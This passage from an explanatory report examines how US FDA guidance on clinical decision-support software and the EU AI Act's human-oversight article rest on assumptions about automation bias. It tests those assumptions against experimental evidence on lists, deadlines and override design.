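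The description gives the doctor no recommendation to accept or reject. The chess experiment suggests that experts can do well with this little help. In the icing simulator, where pilots had to act urgently, wrong information did less harm as a description than as a command. However, nobody tested a plain list of measurements in that simulator. Such a list also leaves more work to the doctor, and someone tired or inexperienced might see the fever and low blood pressure, think of sepsis and start the antibiotics anyway.

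## What regulators assume about explanations and deadlines

Nobody knows how often doctors would catch a mistake like the one in the sepsis alert, but regulators still have to write rules for such software. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, developers of high-risk systems will have to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias. Both rules rest on assumptions about human behaviour, some of which the experiments can test.

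### When American software escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full text, gives the four criteria:

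1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or provides recommendations for it.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

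Software that fails any of these criteria is still a device, and the developer may need FDA clearance or approval to sell it. Under the fourth criterion, the clinician serves as a safeguard. If she can check the recommendation herself, a regulator has less need to check the software first.

The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how they built it and how well it did in tests. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still counts as a medical device, partly because the doctor can't see which facts from the patient's record it used or which mattered most.

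The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet it, but it doesn't ask them to measure overreliance. Software can therefore go unregulated even if no one has measured how often clinicians accept its wrong recommendations.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the FDA's 2022 guidance exempted much less software than its 2019 draft. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 text despite its title, shows that the FDA based this partly on two claims about automation bias. One was that people who see a single output are more likely to accept it without considering other information than people who see a list of options. The other was that urgency increases automation bias because the user has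 too little time to consider anything else. The FDA cited one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings.

Lawyers objected to both the reasoning and its legal basis. Sidley (2022) argued that all decision-support software involves automation, so Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify it. Adding unlikely options to a list might also do more harm than good. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's complaint that the FDA had added the test for time-critical decisions to the law, and that this restricted developers and doctors.

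The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", though Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation. The National Law Review noted that the FDA had kept some of the old wording about time-critical decisions. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to remove a leftover reference.

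| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that gives one specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Claim that people accept a single output more readily than a list | Included | Removed |
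| Claim that urgency increases automation bias | Included | Included |
| Advice to avoid information overload | None | Show the most relevant information first and make further detail available |

The FDA has substantially changed how it treats software that makes a single recommendation. In 2022, its examples of devices included software that picks a specific chemotherapy drug. It now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, provided the software meets the other conditions.

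Little has changed for urgent decisions. The FDA kept the 2022 sentence saying that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails Criterion 4 because clinicians probably won't have time to review the recommendation. The new leniency can apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not to software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms and software that decides whether to transfer stroke patients are still devices, and the software that proposed level 4 for the man with the aching arm would almost certainly be a device too.

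### Are lists safer than single recommendations?

The experiments give little support to the FDA's old claim about lists. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses far more often from a ranked list than from GPT-4's standard output. Lists did help the GPs in Kostopoulou's trials, but those lists came early and didn't recommend a diagnosis. The effect seems to depend on what the list contains and when the doctor sees it, so the FDA had reason to drop the claim.

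Under its replacement, the FDA accepts software that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but as the National Law Review points out, the agency doesn't explain how it will judge that only one option is appropriate. For an individual patient, the software will often have to determine this itself. Suppose a woman sees her GP about months of indigestion caused by stomach cancer, but the software rates everything except reflux as highly improbable. It would show only reflux, and the GP wouldn't see the alternatives that could help her catch the mistake.

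Sidley's objection still has some force, since a list of remote possibilities after every correct diagnosis takes time to read, and doctors may learn to skip it. As a compromise, the software could show only the most dangerous alternative, whenever it hasn't ruled that out with a specific finding. That would be short enough for a busy clinic, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Does urgency increase automation bias?

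The FDA's claim about deadlines has better support, but it is too general. In the alien experiment, timers increased overreliance among people who saw the AI's advice first. But the luggage screeners did not rely more on their signal when they had a shorter time limit, and people who had already given their own answer followed the AI less when they had less time to reconsider.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for still citing only the 2004 paper. This is fair, as the FDA could have cited much better evidence by 2026. The paper also points out that doctors routinely make time-sensitive decisions, but this is a less convincing criticism. Doctors may be good at deciding quickly without being good at checking software quickly. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experienced pathologists moved somewhat further towards the model's estimates when they had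 a ten-second timer.

The rule can be justified without the claim. If a doctor has no time to check a recommendation, the patient's safety depends mainly on the software's accuracy, and somebody should test that before hospitals use it. This is true whether hurried doctors accept too many recommendations or reject too many. The best argument against the rule is that software may help most with urgent decisions. In the alien puzzles, AI-first advice improved accuracy about twice as much with timers as without. If regulation kept a good triage tool out of hospitals for two years, patients would go without that help. The length of such delays and the number of bad tools regulation stops matter more here than the exact size of the effect on automation bias.

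The FDA's rule also doesn't account for a common source of time pressure, the number of patients waiting. Its examples distinguish urgent conditions, such as an acute back injury, from non-urgent ones, such as chronic back pain. For software that passes, the FDA assumes that the professional will "have sufficient time and training" to assess the basis of the recommendations. But a doctor with a full waiting room may have very little time for a non-urgent patient. The specialists in Tao and colleagues' trial spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report, and would hardly have had time to read how the developers trained and tested the software. A tool for a similar American clinic might meet the rule's conditions for review even if almost nobody there had time to check its recommendations.

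The new advice about information overload may help a little, since a study by Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging answers. But someone still has to choose which information is most relevant, and if the software does this, it may put the reflux first and leave the sweating under "further detail".

Nobody has tested whether the material the FDA recommends reduces overreliance under a deadline. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging, because lay people given web sources opened them only about a quarter of the time, even without a time limit.

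### Awareness and the power to override in the EU

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that sort emergency patients or prioritise emergency calls. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, whereas in the United States a doctor's ability to review the software can help exempt it from regulation.

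The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
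- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't mention deadlines, but it requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the "context of use", which a regulator could interpret to include having only a minute to decide.

The evidence that awareness of automation bias helps is mixed. In Skitka and colleagues' flight experiments, teaching students about it reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A persuasive rationale could cause commission errors, but the aid in those experiments gave no such rationale. However, nearly all the pilots with the false fire warning shut down an engine despite a reminder about the other indicators, and the doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to flawed advice after a 20-hour course on AI. Knowing about automation bias probably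 helps most when something on the screen also shows the doctor which patient the advice may be wrong for.

The power to override is necessary but isn't enough, because participants in nearly all the experiments on overreliance had it and still relied too much on the recommendations. The hurried participants in the alien experiment were free to reject every recommendation. Making it as easy to override a recommendation as to accept it might help more. If accepting level 4 takes one click but changing it takes five clicks and a written reason, the doctor has the power that Article 14 requires, but the extra work is a good reason not to use it.

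Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker accepts half of the wrong matches and rejects 10% of the right ones, and their mistakes are independent, the two checks together will let through only 25% of the wrong matches but block 19% of the right ones. If both checkers read the same persuasive rationale, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share of wrong matches they let through could approach 50%. Automation bias persisted in two-person cockpit crews, but those pilots worked together, so the result doesn't show how well separate checks would work. An emergency department would also struggle to find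 a second doctor for every patient.

Critics doubt that oversight can do as much as lawmakers expect. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one who says that too many people see it as "a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures, a problem that Article 14 doesn't address. That is plausible, but a system that is harder to supervise can still be safer. For example, if software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and doctors catch half of its mistakes, five get through, whereas only two get through if better software is wrong in two cases and doctors catch neither.

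### Later dates, and a rule for aviation

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Triage software could plausibly belong to both groups. The EU postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule.

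Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a developer sells the first unit of a triage system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore buy a system in 2031 that has never had to meet Article 14.

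The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations that develop or use AI must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU argued that a stricter duty burdened small companies and didn't suit every organisation. The training that reduced students' commission errors dealt specifically with automation bias. There is little evidence that more general training on AI prevents overreliance, so the weaker duty may reduce safety less than it seems to.

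When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. A display that helps pilots recover from an icing stall would probably qualify as a safety component, because the term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's simulator could already ignore such a display, yet they usually stalled when its information was wrong. An aviation rule that only repeated Article 14's wording would therefore do little to help them. A more useful rule would require manufacturers to test pilots in a simulator with displays that sometimes give wrong information, and to report how often the pilots follow it.
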